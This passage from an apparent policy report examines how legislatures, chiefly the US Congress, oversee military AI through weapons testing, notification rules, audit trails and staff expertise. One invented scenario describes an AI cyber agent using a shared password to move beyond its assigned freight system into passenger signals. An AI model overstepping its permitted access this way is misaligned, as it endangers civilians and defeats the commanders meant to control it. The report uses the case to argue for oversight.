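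3. Report: the director gives an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
4. Delivery: the defence committees receive the report in exactly the form in which the defense secretary received it. The secretary may attach comments.
5. Decision: the Pentagon cannot go on to full-rate production until the committees have the report.

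The fourth step is especially useful to non-specialists. Members of Congress get the tester's own words instead of a figure relayed through several people, and they can understand a finding such as "not effective" without engineering training.

The law leaves two gaps that matter for AI. First, these steps apply only to major programmes, and many AI systems cost too little to count as major unless the director designates them. Second, the Pentagon can go ahead with a weapon that performed badly in tests, because the law requires it to wait for the report but not to follow it. In 1997 service officials disputed whether the director could demand further tests once full production had begun. That question matters more for software, which suppliers keep updating.

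### What the testers used to find

GAO examined the testing of 13 weapons for its 1997 review. The Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, is the most instructive for AI. The army had made more than 50 design changes since the missile's operational test in 1993. It considered technical tests sufficient and planned to start full production more than a year before the next operational test. The testing office insisted on testing before full production, and on soldiers carrying the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, and the army redesigned the part.

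In another case, the office insisted that ordinary crews test a new radar system for the AWACS surveillance aircraft. The air force had to leave out people who had flown in the engineering trials and knew the system too well.

Service testers told GAO that much of the extra testing was unnecessary or more than they could afford. They had a point, since a tester can always ask for one more trial, and a Pentagon advisory panel had complained of unnecessary oversight in 1993. GAO was also not entirely neutral, since in 1994 it had opposed an attempt to weaken the testing office. But the army's own plan would have found the Javelin's faulty harness only after production had started.

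The complaints nearly led Congress to abolish the office. In December 1995 a senator who had helped write the 1983 law warned colleagues that negotiators on the defence bill were deciding whether to do so (Congressional Record, 1995).

### The cuts of May 2025

Hegseth's memo of 27 May 2025 left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the civilian posts by area:

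| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

GAO's overall figure for May 2025 is higher than this total. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported it as 126 authorised posts, 106 of them filled. The office therefore lost two thirds or three quarters of its civilian posts, depending on the starting figure, and had regained 15 by January. None of the areas in the table is devoted to AI.

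Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. His case has some merit, because the services run their own tests and GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. But by May 2026 the Pentagon had not given GAO any analysis to justify the cuts.

The officials who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. They also feared that weapons would reach the troops with undocumented faults. The testing office's staff lost access to its test records for about two months after Hegseth's memo ended support from the contractor that managed them. This loss is stronger evidence than the officials' fears, because testers have an interest in a larger testing office.

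The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though other counts differ and some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. For AI, the more worrying gap is in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track for prototypes and new equipment, where the list included only 15 of about 110 projects in February 2026. The testers told GAO that the services could use this track to avoid operational tests. An AI system bought that way could reach a unit without anyone from the testing office having seen it work.

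In a June 2025 letter, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren called on Hegseth to reverse the decision (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). In October, she and Donald Norcross, a Democrat in the House, warned that the cuts put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). Congress then ordered the secretary, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, to request enough money for the office to do its job. The administration still proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds for fiscal 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft.

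### The missing reports

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to its annual reports from its website, and readers now need a Pentagon identity card to open them. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. That worry is reasonable for future reports, because AI is good at such work, but it is a weak reason to hide the old ones, which foreign intelligence services have had years to copy.

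The law also requires a public version of each annual report. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, points to a separate law requiring the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress online. In August, POGO found that many of the files were still on the Pentagon's site, available to anyone who knew the address, and published its own collection.

Members of Congress can still get the reports, but they are now harder to get for the journalists, university engineers and retired testers who might alert a legislator to an alarming passage deep in a long report.

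On 12 August Warren and Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions about the cuts and the reports and asked for answers by 26 August. They asked, for example, what analysis had preceded the cuts and whether arms companies had helped choose which programmes to remove from the oversight list. No public reply has turned up. Both belong to the minority party, so they cannot issue a subpoena, and the office's legal duty to answer applies to committees, which the majority controls.

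### What testing AI adds

The drone-video program from the first chapter, which picks out armoured vehicles, would give even a fully staffed testing office three additional problems.

An AI program can fail when it meets data unlike its training data, such as snow or new camouflage. Engineers roughly know why a rifle behaves differently in the cold, but the program's makers may not be able to predict how it will fail. Testers therefore have to try the program in the conditions the army expects to meet and have someone play an enemy who is trying to fool it. The testing office has done this with older weapons, for example by insisting on realistic countermeasures in tests of an air force bomb that found tanks by their heat.

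Another is the operator's trust. Someone who has seen a program make 95 good suggestions will tend to accept the 96th without checking it carefully, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Suppose the program marks 5% of tractors as tanks. If operators catch half of these errors, 2.5% of tractors remain marked as tanks. If they catch only one in ten, 4.5% do, and the human check has hardly helped. Testers can measure this by adding known errors to the feed and counting how many the operators reject in the time they would have in battle. The operators should be ordinary soldiers, like the AWACS crews.

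Each update to a model can also invalidate earlier test results. Repeating every trial after every update would be too slow, but testers can run each new version on a set of images that the supplier has never seen. They have to keep the images secret, because a model trained on them would score well on the test even if it performed poorly on other images.

### Fifty-nine trials without a failure

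A legislator doesn't need much statistics to judge a test result, but one calculation is worth knowing. Suppose the program fails on 5% of trials. It then has a 95% chance of getting through one trial, and the chance of getting through 59 in a row is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, or just under 5%.

If the program completes 59 trials without a failure, either its failure rate is below about 5% or it was lucky in a way that happens less than one time in twenty. Statisticians say the result supports a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives approximately the same limit, so 300 trials give 3/300, or 1%. By the exact calculation, the HX-2's 17 successful flights out of 17 supported only a failure rate below about 16%.

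Even one failure increases the number of trials needed to support the same 5% limit from 59 to 93. A 1% error rate can still mean many errors. If the program classifies 10,000 tractors and marks 1% of them as tanks, it misidentifies 100 tractors.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and 59 frames of the same tank from the same flight are closer to one trial than to 59. The result also applies only to the conditions tested, so 300 perfect trials in dry summer weather are not evidence of how a system performs in snow. An army that wants to show a failure rate below 1% in each of five kinds of weather needs about 1,500 trials. Spreading 300 trials over the five gives 60 for each, which is enough to show only a rate below 5%.

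Repeated attempts are easier to overlook. Suppose a supplier submits ten versions of the program, one after another, each with a true failure rate of 5%. The chance that at least one gets through 59 trials without a failure is about 39%. If the army reports only the successful attempt, the result looks the same as a good program's.

### Questions a legislator can ask

A single accuracy percentage can also mislead. If one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, a program that labels every vehicle a tractor is 99% accurate and useless. Members can get further by asking for numbers they can check themselves:

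| Question | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| How many trials were there, and how many failures? | Two whole numbers, not a percentage |
| What counted as a failure? | Separate figures for missed tanks and for tractors marked as tanks |
| In which conditions did you test it, and which did you leave out? | A list that covers weather, jamming and camouflage, with the number of trials for each |
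| Who operated it? | Ordinary soldiers, and the share of planted errors they rejected |
| Who set the pass mark, and when? | Someone outside the project, before the trials |
| How many earlier versions failed? | Every attempt, including those the supplier withdrew |
| Is the version in service the one you tested? | Version numbers, and the date of the last repeat test |

Officials may need a closed session to answer some of these questions, but asking them reveals no sensitive information. An official who cannot answer the first question has no evidence that the program works.

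### Who else works for Congress

Congress has far more help than the other legislatures described so far. Each of its two armed services committees employs dozens of staff, many of whom have worked in the Pentagon or the military. Few of them are AI specialists, though, and they must cover the whole defence budget. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings for members, much as POST does for the UK Parliament.

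GAO can inspect the Pentagon's files. It examined the testing office in response to a request in a Senate report, briefed committee staff in May 2026 and published its findings at the end of June, 13 months after the cuts. It can recommend changes but not order them. Warren and Norcross wrote that the Pentagon had not yet acted on any of the 13 recommendations in a GAO report from the previous December on test policy. The Pentagon also blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter, saying it contained controlled information.

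GAO's work on AI has mostly found gaps in staffing and guidance. In 2023 it reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI and had not fully worked out who belonged to its AI workforce. In October 2026 it turned to the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February. Such findings are useful, since three people can't check much, but they don't show members of Congress whether any particular system works.

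Congress once had a body better suited to that kind of question, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office employed about 140 people under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. In 1988 it studied the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield, which nobody could test in a real nuclear war. It concluded that the system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was needed. Legislators could read and use this technical judgement before most of the money was spent.

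The new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save about $20 million a year, a few months before congressional negotiators considered abolishing the testing office. Members had complained, often with reason, that the assessment office's studies took too long, and a year-long study would be of limited use for an AI model that changes every few weeks. GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019, which fills part of the gap. But technology assessors examine whether a planned system could work, while testers examine whether the finished system does, so restoring the assessment office would not make up for weakening the testing office.

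### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban weapons that find and attack targets on their own, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that some news reports have said it does. The directive requires human judgement over the use of force, but this does not mean a human in the loop (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

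The directive is stricter about testing. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, it must be tested again, so the United States has, on paper, the rule on updates that Britain and Germany lack.

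The description above is of the directive's January 2023 version. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and no public record of a new version has turned up. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they may know more than the public does.

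Otherwise, Congress has mostly asked for information. The act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Another provision, summarised in the legislation database ETO AGORA, would require the secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements, and to give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice would be valuable because it would tell the committees which weapon had been exempted from some of the checks.

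The bill for fiscal 2027 may go further. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate version would also have the Pentagon assess whether soldiers lose essential skills when they rely on AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the rest of the text as largely supportive of military AI. The House version mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon's update of the directive. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put firm limits into the final act, which members were still negotiating in early December.

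### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a strike destroyed a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian officials said the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base, in a building that had once belonged to the base.

Some reports said that AI had identified the school as a target. Others, citing people who knew of a preliminary military inquiry, blamed American officers for relying on old intelligence that still listed the building as part of the base. In March more than a hundred House Democrats reportedly asked Hegseth whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to select the school. In the weeks after the strike, the Pentagon said publicly that it was investigating. The American commander in the region confirmed that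 his forces used AI to sift data and said that humans made the final decisions about what to strike.

These accounts are compatible. A program that ranks targets from a database will treat an out-of-date entry like any other, and a reviewer who has approved a long list of good suggestions may well approve that one too. So if Congress asks "was it AI?", the Pentagon could truthfully answer no and still leave out most of what Congress needs to know. Congress would learn more by asking when somebody last checked the entry for that building, how long the reviewer had, and how many of the program's suggestions reviewers rejected that day. If they rejected none, the human decision was probably a formality.

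Directive 3000.09 would not necessarily have helped, because it covers weapons, and Maven only helps people choose what to attack. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets, so that the directive's testing rules would apply to it. The executive must notify Congress of covert action and some cyber operations, but not of a strike on a target that software proposed.

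### The dispute with Anthropic

The day before the strike, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts. The Pentagon had demanded full access to the company's models. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow the models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such weapons might be critical to national defence but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them.

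The Pentagon believed it should be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. There is a good democratic argument for this, because Feaver's rule that civilians have the right to be wrong applies against companies as well as generals, and nobody elected Anthropic. A limit in a supplier's contract is also fragile, since the state can change supplier, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once. But Amodei was also giving evidence that his company's product wasn't good enough for a customer's purpose, which suppliers seldom volunteer. Punishing the company for its refusal may teach other suppliers not to disclose such doubts.

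Senior senators from both parties reportedly wrote privately to the two sides, urging them to settle. Anthropic instead challenged the designation in court. The public information available to Congress came largely from the two sides' own statements. The Congressional Research Service could tell members only that the Pentagon was "not publicly known" to be using Claude or any similar model inside autonomous weapons, though members with security clearances may have heard more.

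The two sides disagreed partly about who should set the limits, a political question that Congress could settle by law, as Kelly's provision tries to do. They also disagreed about whether the models were reliable enough, which Congress cannot settle by voting. A committee could have asked the testing director whether any such model had passed an operational test for use in an autonomous weapon, and the director would have been legally required to reply. But the director's office had 45 civilian posts in January and no area devoted to AI, so it might not have known the answer.

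## Proposals for informing and equipping parliaments

Legislators can ask for a system's test results only if they know the system exists, and governments rarely announce their most secret uses of AI. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) proposes requiring governments to tell a parliamentary committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system to attack computer networks. The proposal covers only cyber weapons, but a similar notice could work for drones or for software that picks targets. Other proposals aim to improve the records that armed forces keep, or parliaments' ability to understand them.

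### How the 72-hour notice would work

- Trigger: the government authorises a system that can start attacks without a human approving each one, for an offensive operation that might affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools are exempt.
- Recipient: a parliamentary committee with a legal right to see secrets, such as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee or the intelligence committees of the US Congress.
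- Deadline: 72 hours after authorisation, whether or not the operation has begun.
- Content: the government confirms that it has established who deployed the system and who commands it, and that someone has assessed whether the likely harm to civilians is proportionate. It also describes the target and the foreseeable side effects. It keeps the underlying evidence to itself.
- Follow-up: the committee may question the technical staff who reviewed the deployment, in closed session, and then publish a redacted finding. A government that fails to notify comes under a separate duty to report.

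The proposal includes questioning because a written confirmation is easy to fake. An official who never examined the authorisation would find it harder to keep up a false story through several rounds of questions. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this is police-patrol oversight, which legislators tend to neglect. They hope that a dated notice will turn an open-ended search into a limited task, though nobody has tested this with secret operations. Poland's experience offers some support, as the Sejm's defence committee did its best work on the budget, which arrived every September.

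The first confirmation has a drafting problem. The paper takes its test for command responsibility from the statute of the International Criminal Court, under which a commander is responsible if he failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful acts that he knew or should have known about. No government would confirm before an operation that its own general met this test. The confirmation is presumably meant only to record who gave the order and what that person knew about the system. The paper does identify a related loophole. If the duty depends on an internal finding, a government can escape it by never making the finding. The paper therefore proposes attaching the duty to the authorisation itself.

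The paper's historical evidence is thin. It finds that no legislature reviewed any of three cyber operations in advance: Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme discovered in 2010; NotPetya, Russian malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure. But a notification law would have changed little in Russia or China, where parliament does not act as an independent check. Stuxnet might not have triggered a notice either, because the paper describes it as human-supervised.

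### What American law already requires

The proposal borrows from American rules on covert action, meaning operations in which the government hides its role. The president ordinarily reports these operations to the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may at first tell only eight senior members but must inform the full committees later.

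Military cyber operations fall under other laws, and the defence committees receive a briefing on them every quarter. Malik and colleagues contrast this briefing, which can cover three months of cyber attacks, with the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* (2016), which gives the Pentagon 48 hours to report an operation such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person. They conclude that neither set of committees sees a record of each deployment.

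That conclusion is too strong, because the paper omits two other duties in the U.S. Code. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" military cyber operation, which generally means one against a country or terrorist group that the United States is not openly fighting, with at least a medium risk of, for example, collateral effects or political retaliation. It must give the same notice after using as a weapon any cyber capability that a military department has approved under international law. Covert actions and agreed training exercises are exempt from both duties. The law on quarterly briefings itself refers to the first duty.

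The gap is therefore narrower. The 48-hour notice period starts when the Pentagon acts, not when it authorises the action, and neither law requires the notice to say whether the software made its own decisions. The split between committees also causes confusion. *The Bloody Nose* (2019), a law-journal article, imagines an intelligence committee staff member accusing an agency of failing to report a military cyber operation, after which the agency's lawyer has to work out whether it owed that committee a report.

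A better model for AI may be the rule on "military information support", roughly what armies used to call psychological operations. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 48 hours of carrying out a new plan, and again after any change in a plan's scope. Under a similar rule for AI, legislators would receive another notice when an update let a system do something new.

Congress has chosen slower reports for autonomous weapons. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons must list waivers of senior review with their dates, systems still under review and systems that failed to win approval. The main text must be unclassified. The list of refusals could be the most informative part, since a review process that has never refused a weapon may not be rigorous. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons as a notable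 provision of the defence act for fiscal 2026.

### Six committees and the operations they may not see

Malik and colleagues scored six parliamentary committees on five features. The table shows three of these and the main legal obstacle each committee faces. The other two features are whether a committee can hear secrets in closed session, which all but India's can, and whether its remit covers AI and cyber operations. Most of the obstacles concern this remit.

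| Committee | Legal right to secrets | Power to compel evidence | Public findings | Main obstacle to receiving the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the prime minister's review | It may not consider ongoing operations |
| United States: intelligence committees | Yes | Yes | Limited | Military operations go to other committees |
| India: Standing Committee on Defence | No | No | No | It has no right to operational secrets |
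| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | The government must inform it but can refuse | No | Limited | It oversees the intelligence services, not the military's cyber forces |
| France: Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | Yes | Limited | Yearly report | It may not see ongoing operations or the instructions behind them |
| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | It may not review past, current or planned operations |

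Five of the six committees can handle secrets, but by the paper's count, at most one could lawfully receive a 72-hour notice today. The notice always concerns a particular operation that is planned or under way, and most of the laws governing these committees exclude such operations. The possible exception is the American pair of committees, and only for covert action. The paper explains the pattern as a bargain in which parliaments gained access to secrets by promising not to second-guess operations in progress.

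In Britain, the committee can consider an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over, so the prime minister can veto scrutiny of the government. Canada, which is not among the six, has a milder rule. A minister can stop the parliamentarians' security committee from reviewing an ongoing operation if a review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the bar ends when the operation does. The most useful idea in Malik and colleagues' paper is to add a duty to give notice when an operation is authorised. The minister could still postpone the review, but not the notice, so somebody outside the executive would hold a record made before any embarrassment arose.

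The scores deserve some caution. Three separate instances of a language model repeated the scoring, agreeing with one another on 30 of 36 judgements but matching the paper's scores exactly on only 53%. Instances of the same model are likely to share mistakes, so their agreement with the paper is more informative than their agreement with one another. The main finding still holds because anyone can read the exclusions in the statutes. But five of the six bodies oversee intelligence services, whereas defence committees usually oversee military AI. Ukraine's defence committee, whose members can see secret material connected with their work, might have scored better.

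### One invented operation

Suppose that at nine on a Monday morning a general authorises an AI agent to disrupt a hostile state's railway, so that the state cannot move missiles to the border. The two countries are not at war. The agent will find its own way into the freight-scheduling system, without anyone approving the individual steps. It starts on Tuesday at midnight. On Wednesday it uses a shared password to get into the passenger signals, and on Friday at noon the general stops it.

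| Rules | Who learns of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed notice | A committee cleared for secrets | By nine on Thursday morning |
| American law, as a military operation | The defence committees | Between midnight on Thursday and noon on Sunday, depending on when the 48 hours start |
| American law, as covert action | The intelligence committees, or eight senior members | Normally before it starts |
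| British law | The Intelligence and Security Committee | After Friday, if the prime minister agrees that it is over |
| Australian law | Nobody on the intelligence committee | Never |

For a fast operation like this, the committee might hear less than a day sooner under the proposal than under existing American military law. The proposal would make a bigger difference if the general authorised the agent in March and used it in June, because the committee would then have months to ask questions.

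By Thursday the committee would know that the target was freight scheduling and that some passengers could expect delays. Members could understand this without technical training. They might not know about the signals, because the notice describes what the government foresaw on Monday and the proposal requires no second notice when things go wrong. They would also have no way to judge whether the agent was likely to stay inside the freight system, which is the main concern.

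In the closed session, a member might ask how often the agent had left its assigned network in trials. If the answer was "never, in twelve trials", an adviser could point out that this shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 22%. But the member would have to think of the question, and the official might not have the figure. The notice should therefore include the software version, the number of trials and failures, and the conditions the testers left out, all of which would fit on one page.

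The notice would narrow the knowledge gap between ministry and parliament, mainly by telling legislators that an operation exists. It would do little about what the supplier knows and the state does not. Governments would have to write short notices and make their reviewers available, while parliaments would need a secure room and a technical adviser. The greater difficulty is political, because every country in the study would have to amend its laws. Members told about a secret operation might also be unable to criticise it in public. No parliament has adopted the proposal, although Congress already has most of its elements in place.

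### Advice addressed mostly to the executive

DCAF's 2025 briefing takes a broader approach and gives each group involved in defence its own tasks. The armed forces would audit AI systems from development to use and disclose unclassified facts about their data and algorithms. Ministries would publish assessments of how the systems performed in operations and report regularly to parliamentary committees and auditors. The committees would mainly keep in touch with outside experts, but would also protect whistleblowers and receive complaints.

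The performance assessments would be valuable to a committee that could get them, but the advice sets no deadline or minimum content, so a ministry could publish a favourable summary and claim to have followed it. Suppliers would lose some of their information advantage through disclosure about algorithms, as would the ministry through regular reports. The ministry's few specialists would have to do most of the work. No parliament seems to have adopted the advice as a package. Britain's yearly report on responsible AI is similar in form, but it does not cover how any particular system performs.

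*Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, calls for an audit trail covering a system's whole life. The trail would log the training data, the model's settings, each software patch, the outputs and the points where humans intervened. The commission, which the Dutch government launched in 2023, also wants repeat checks after significant updates, a system for reporting incidents, and an international network of experts to help states that have few of their own.

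The commission also recommends adapting "model cards" for military use. A model card is a short summary of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. A committee needs almost exactly this information with a notice, though someone would still have to check it against the trial results. For civilian systems, the commission points to Canada, which requires an impact assessment during procurement, sorts systems into four levels of risk and publishes the results.

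Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, show how much of this armed forces could do with procedures they already have. Both work at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and they look to these procedures partly because new treaties are hard to negotiate at present. For the program that picks out armoured vehicles in drone video, their approach would run roughly as follows:

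1. The contract requires the supplier to document its training data and pass specified tests.
2. Operating procedures state who may switch the program on, what they must check first and how to override it.
3. Rules of engagement limit the area and the time in which it may operate, and say when a human must confirm a target.
4. A logbook records orders, the program's suggestions and any incidents.
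5. After a mission, the unit reviews what went wrong and changes the procedures.

Keeping logs and holding reviews is easy by the standards of defence reform, because soldiers already know how to do both. Contract terms reduce the supplier's advantage, and logs give civilian officials something to compare with an officer's account. Persi Paoli and Afina acknowledge that the strength of such internal tools varies between states. The people under scrutiny would also write the logs, so software should record the program's suggestions automatically wherever possible.

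These measures help legislators only if they can see the records. GC REAIM has specific guidance for militaries, policymakers and industry but no separate guidance for parliaments, even though one of its commissioners, Kenneth Payne, had advised the British sub-committee. Some armed forces already use many of these procedures, but no parliament is known to have secured a regular right to read AI logs. A parliament could start by asking for quarterly counts of the program's suggestions, the suggestions operators rejected, and the incidents units reported.

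### What parliaments have tried themselves

*Parliamentary oversight of AI* (Inter-Parliamentary Union, 2026) summarises a webinar that the Union, the worldwide association of parliaments, held on 20 May 2026. The two main speakers came from South Africa and Ireland. They discussed civilian AI, but military AI presents the same problem of generalists overseeing specialists.

South Africa has given the work to an existing committee on communications and digital technologies. Its chair, Khusela Sangoni, said that parliaments cannot effectively regulate what they do not yet fully understand, and parliament is introducing basic AI training for members. The committee can also learn from the draft national AI policy that the country published for comment in early 2026 and then withdrew after members of the public pointed out, among other things, that AI had written parts of it. The draft's own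 reviewers had missed this or let it pass.

Ireland created a committee solely for AI in November 2024, with a term of two and a half years. It can examine the use of AI in every government department and draws on a council of academics. This remit seems to include the defence department, but the committee has organised its work around democracy, education, justice, public services and deepfakes. Its deputy chair, James Geoghegan, reported that a permanent committee might work best. The experience of Britain's temporary House of Lords committee, which could not follow up its own inquiry, supports his view.

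The Inter-Parliamentary Union drew six principles from these cases and the discussion. Parliaments should treat oversight as continuous, start from existing laws, build their own expertise, involve the public, pay attention to cybersecurity and learn from one another. Building expertise matters most for defence. Training and advisers help members understand what a ministry sends, but do not oblige the ministry to send anything. This proposal mainly requires salaries and members' time, which are small compared with a weapons contract, although Hungary's legislators in the 1990s would not give up an evening for a course on security. It has the best record of adoption of all these proposals, but neither parliament reported using it to examine military AI.

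### AI tools for committee staff

AI might do some of the work that committees lack the staff to do. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that American agencies have long needed experts to handle complex problems, but that this expertise makes them hard for Congress, courts and the public to oversee. He thinks AI could make oversight easier by explaining technical records in plain language, exposing the assumptions behind a conclusion and letting overseers query thousands of pages cheaply. DCAF likewise suggests that oversight bodies use AI to look for waste and fraud in defence spending and to automate parts of an audit.

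The Bundestag's budget committee would be a good place to try this. It received 103 large procurement papers in 2025, and a tool could search each one for a right to test software updates, or compare its price with that of an earlier contract. The tool should cite the page for every answer so that staff could check the answer before a legislator used it in a hearing. Such a tool could have helped the single adviser to Poland's defence committee in the 1990s compare a hundred pages of budget figures with the previous year's.

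A language model could have done very little with Hungary's six-page budget, because it can interpret a record but cannot recover what a ministry left out. A model that guesses at the missing information may be worse than none. A good one might still notice that a test report omits fog or jamming, which would give members a question to ask. But if the committee's chair wants to protect the minister, there will be no hearing, however good the summary. Caputo accepts that better information does not guarantee oversight, since he treats understanding as a precondition for accountability and not as accountability itself. He also warns against letting AI settle disputes about values while appearing neutral. One such dispute is how many tractors an army may mistake for tanks, and legislators should not leave it to a language model.

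Secrecy adds to the cost, because staff cannot paste classified test results into a public chatbot and parliament would need an approved model on its own secure computers. If the ministry ran that system, it could see what the committee was asking. If the same company supplied both the army's AI and the committee's, members would have reason to consult a second tool, or at least a human adviser, when the two systems agreed. Ministries will also have these tools, and may use them to produce longer reports.

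Caputo's legal proposals would partly address the problem of missing records by requiring agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The law would also specify which updates need a new official process. The proposals are meant for civilian agencies, but a rule on updates could also help Britain define the "material changes" that call for a new legal review of a weapon. The dossier would reduce the supplier's information advantage over the state and, if committees could read it, the ministry's advantage over parliament.

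Parliaments have begun to use AI tools for ordinary work. Irish members can use Microsoft Copilot under controlled conditions, and South Africa's parliament is exploring AI for tracking bills, transcribing debates and supporting research, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union. Neither parliament reported using AI on classified defence papers.

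## What carries over from post-communist reform to military AI

All six countries give elected civilians some legal power over their armed forces. They differ more in whether anyone independent of the army and the supplier can tell those civilians how well a system works. The table's row for Hungary describes the 1990s, and the rows for Poland and Ukraine cover both the 1990s and 2026.

| Country | Formal powers | Civilian staff | Independent technical knowledge | Access to test results | What scrutiny changed |
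|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | The minister commands the general staff; the Sejm votes on the budget | One adviser for the defence committee in 2000 | Auditors who check spending; the AI experts sit in the army's cyber command | None on public record | Exposed some spending abuses; no visible effect on the Maven purchase |
| Hungary | Parliament approved the budget and troop movements across the border | Nearly half the ministry's staff, many of them retired officers; one lawyer for the committee | Auditors who checked spending; British reviewers in 1995–96 | No AI to test; the whole defence budget ran to six pages | Officers' education; the general staff stayed separate |
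| Ukraine | The defence committee approves purchase plans; members may see secrets | Technologists joined the ministry in 2026; the committee had no analysts in 2000 | Records of drone missions, which the ministry holds | A legal right to ask, with no known use | Journalists and investigators exposed inflated prices |
| Britain | Committees question ministers but cannot stop a contract | Permanent committee staff; one specialist adviser for the Commons inquiry | Audit and science offices, which do not test systems | None on public record | The ministry publishes its ethics panel's minutes |
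| Germany | The budget committee can refuse any contract above €25 million | Members' assistants and party staff | Court of Audit; office of technology assessment | The public knows that the drones passed live-warhead tests; members may know more | A lower spending limit; large orders wait for qualification |
| United States | Congress sets the budget in detail and can legislate and subpoena | Dozens of staff on each armed services committee | The Pentagon's testing office, now much smaller; GAO | Committees receive reports on major programmes by law | Testers' demands led to a redesign of the Javelin before full production |

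Legislators scrutinised the weapons themselves in only two of the six countries, the United States and Germany, and they had very different resources. The US Congress had a specialised testing office and plenty of staff. German members of parliament had a veto, but they relied on their assistants and had about two weeks for the review.

### The analogy as an argument

In post-communist countries in the 1990s, civilians who had legal power over the army but no staff able to judge its advice controlled it only in name. Civilians who oversee military AI often also have legal power without such staff, so their control will probably be nominal too.

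The premise about AI is mostly true, with Congress as a partial exception. The premise about the 1990s is harder to establish, because a lack of staff was never the only problem. Betz lists four weaknesses shared by the parliaments of Poland, Hungary, Russia and Ukraine: too little analytical support, inexperience in defence, budgets without enough detail, and members with no strong interest in the subject. These occurred together, so his cases can't isolate the effect of better staffing.

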